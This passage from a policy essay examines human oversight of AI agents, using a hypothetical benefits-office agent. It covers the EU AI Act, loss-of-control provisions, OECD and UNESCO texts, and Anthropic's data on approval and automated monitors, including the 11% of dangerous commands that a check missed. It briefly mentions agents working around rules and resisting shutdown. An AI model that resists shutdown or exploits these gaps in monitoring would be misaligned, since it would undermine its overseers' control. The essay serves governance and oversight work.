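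A stop function also needs to account for agents halted partway through a task. If a supervisor halts the agent after it has closed an applicant's old claim but before it has opened the new one, the applicant has neither. In a safe state, existing payments would continue, unsent letters would stay unsent, and staff would have a list of unfinished tasks. The stop function must also halt every agent involved. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

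Until Article 14 of the AI Act applies, Article 22 of the GDPR is the office's main constraint. Closing an application probably has a legal effect on the applicant, even if the agent records it as routine administration. After the SCHUFA ruling, a court could also treat one step in an agent's chain of actions as a separate decision.

### Loss of control and the international texts

The AI Act also regulates the general-purpose models on which most agents run, whatever the agents do. Providers can use the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess. The code defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories set out in advance what risk they consider acceptable,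 test the model, and hold it back if the risk is too high. They also have to consider which tools the model can use and how much human oversight it has.

The code thus covers the models behind some agents that Article 14 does not cover, but it concerns very large-scale harm, so it does not help the applicant whose letter went to the wrong address. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, finds that the governance challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents.

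Neither the OECD Recommendation nor the UNESCO Recommendation has separate rules for agents, though both apply to them. The OECD's call for ways to override, repair and decommission a system applies directly. The OECD's four levels of autonomy work only if an office applies them to each kind of action, because the same agent might send reminders by itself but wait for approval before closing a claim. UNESCO's demand that a human make the final decision when effects are hard to reverse suits agents better, because it can apply to a single action. UNESCO also accepts that people cede control in "limited contexts", but that hardly describes an agent with access to all of an office's email and records. According to an article from United Nations University, which is separate from UNESCO, human oversight remains central because agents can generate convincing accounts of their reasoning but do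 not bear responsibility for the results. The article cites UNESCO's text on this subject.

The OECD's recent publications mostly describe what organisations do. Its *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 developers, companies and public bodies. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, according to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026). They usually limited an agent's tasks and required human approval for irreversible actions such as payments or deleting data. The researchers contacted 74 organisations, and those that agreed to talk may well be more careful than the rest.

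Other organisations report on their own practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of 31 reporting organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight assessed the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. One very small firm asks of each tool "what it could do without human action", which would also be a good question for the benefits office.

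Governments are still working out their own approach. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), an OECD working group of officials writes that the capabilities of agentic AI are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep it safe and trustworthy.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The best measurements come from programming, where agents are most common. Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, studied users of its programming agent, Claude Code. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent work with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

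Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The figures do not measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in complex ones, so they were less involved where the work was probably harder to check. Both figures are upper estimates, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

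Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This alone proves little, since most requests are probably safe. To test approval directly, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. An automated check that uses AI to block risky actions assessed the same commands.

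| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, calculated from the published counts, so adding human approval to the automated check would have caught almost no additional dangerous commands. The testers also got worse as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

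This is strong evidence against asking one person to approve every action. It is weaker evidence for the automated check, which Anthropic sells as part of its product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic reports the share of errors the check caught, but not how many safe commands it would have blocked in the experiment. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

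Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests for permission. Many of these rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to a command that follows dozens of others. In the benefits office, a handler who saw the plan "close the application if there is no reply in two weeks" might ask what happens to people who have moved.

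### Proposals for overseeing agents

One proposal is to require human approval only for consequential or irreversible actions. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If the benefits agent had the same share, a handler would review 16 of its 2,000 daily actions, which would take 80 minutes at five minutes each. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. Closing an incomplete application looks reversible, so it might be left off the list, but its effect on the applicant depends on what the housing department does next.

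Limits on an agent's permissions apply even when nobody is watching. The office could let the agent read employment records and draft letters, but give it no technical means of closing a claim. It could also cap the number of letters per day. A supervisor would monitor the agent within those limits and step in if necessary. The limits would make the agent less useful, and monitoring may become less reliable as systems improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier systems are becoming harder to oversee.

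Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to prescribe particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action. It wants policymakers to focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. Its own experiment supports the objection to constant approval. But the company benefits commercially when its agents work with fewer interruptions. A regulator can also check whether someone approved an action much more easily than whether people can intervene effectively.

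AI systems can take over some of the checking. Cursor, which also makes a programming tool, reports that its automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that Anthropic's check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

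The supplier could build in such a check as one of several measures, but Article 14 would still require human oversight. Somebody would have to test the check, decide what it should block and look at what it missed. If the agent and the check run on similar models, they may make similar mistakes. A check that reviews one action at a time would probably approve each step towards the applicant's eviction, as the handlers did.

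Microsoft has proposed changing the agent's priorities instead. Its draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This would help when an agent can reach its goal only by exceeding its permissions, but it would not help the applicant with the old address, because the agent in her case broke no rule. The draft did not yet guide training, and Microsoft planned to use a revised version from 2027.

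Passi and Singh put more of the responsibility on organisations. They say builders should give users practical ways to constrain an agent before it starts and to trace a result back to the steps that produced it. Deployers should assign oversight only to people with the necessary time, training, authority and expertise, and should ensure access to records and independent review when something goes wrong. This is close to human-in-command, since the head of the office would have to arrange it before the agent starts work. Without these measures, Passi and Singh warn, users risk becoming what Elish called moral crumple zones.

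The last option is not to use an agent. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whose work Anthropic cites, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risk grows with autonomy. Applying this argument to every agent would also rule out uses where mistakes do little harm, such as tidying a programmer's test files. The argument is much more convincing for agents that handle claims people rely on to pay their rent. But an office that refuses an agent has to accept slower decisions, and applicants who wait longer for their money can also fall behind on rent.

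The benefits office could make the choice by testing whole chains of actions. The supervisor might give the agent 20 old applications in a test environment, each with an outdated address, and see whether its overseers notice the error before the agent closes the claim. If they miss most of the errors, the office could let the agent collect documents and have staff close the claims. If they also fail to notice when the agent collects the wrong documents, the office should not use it for benefit claims.
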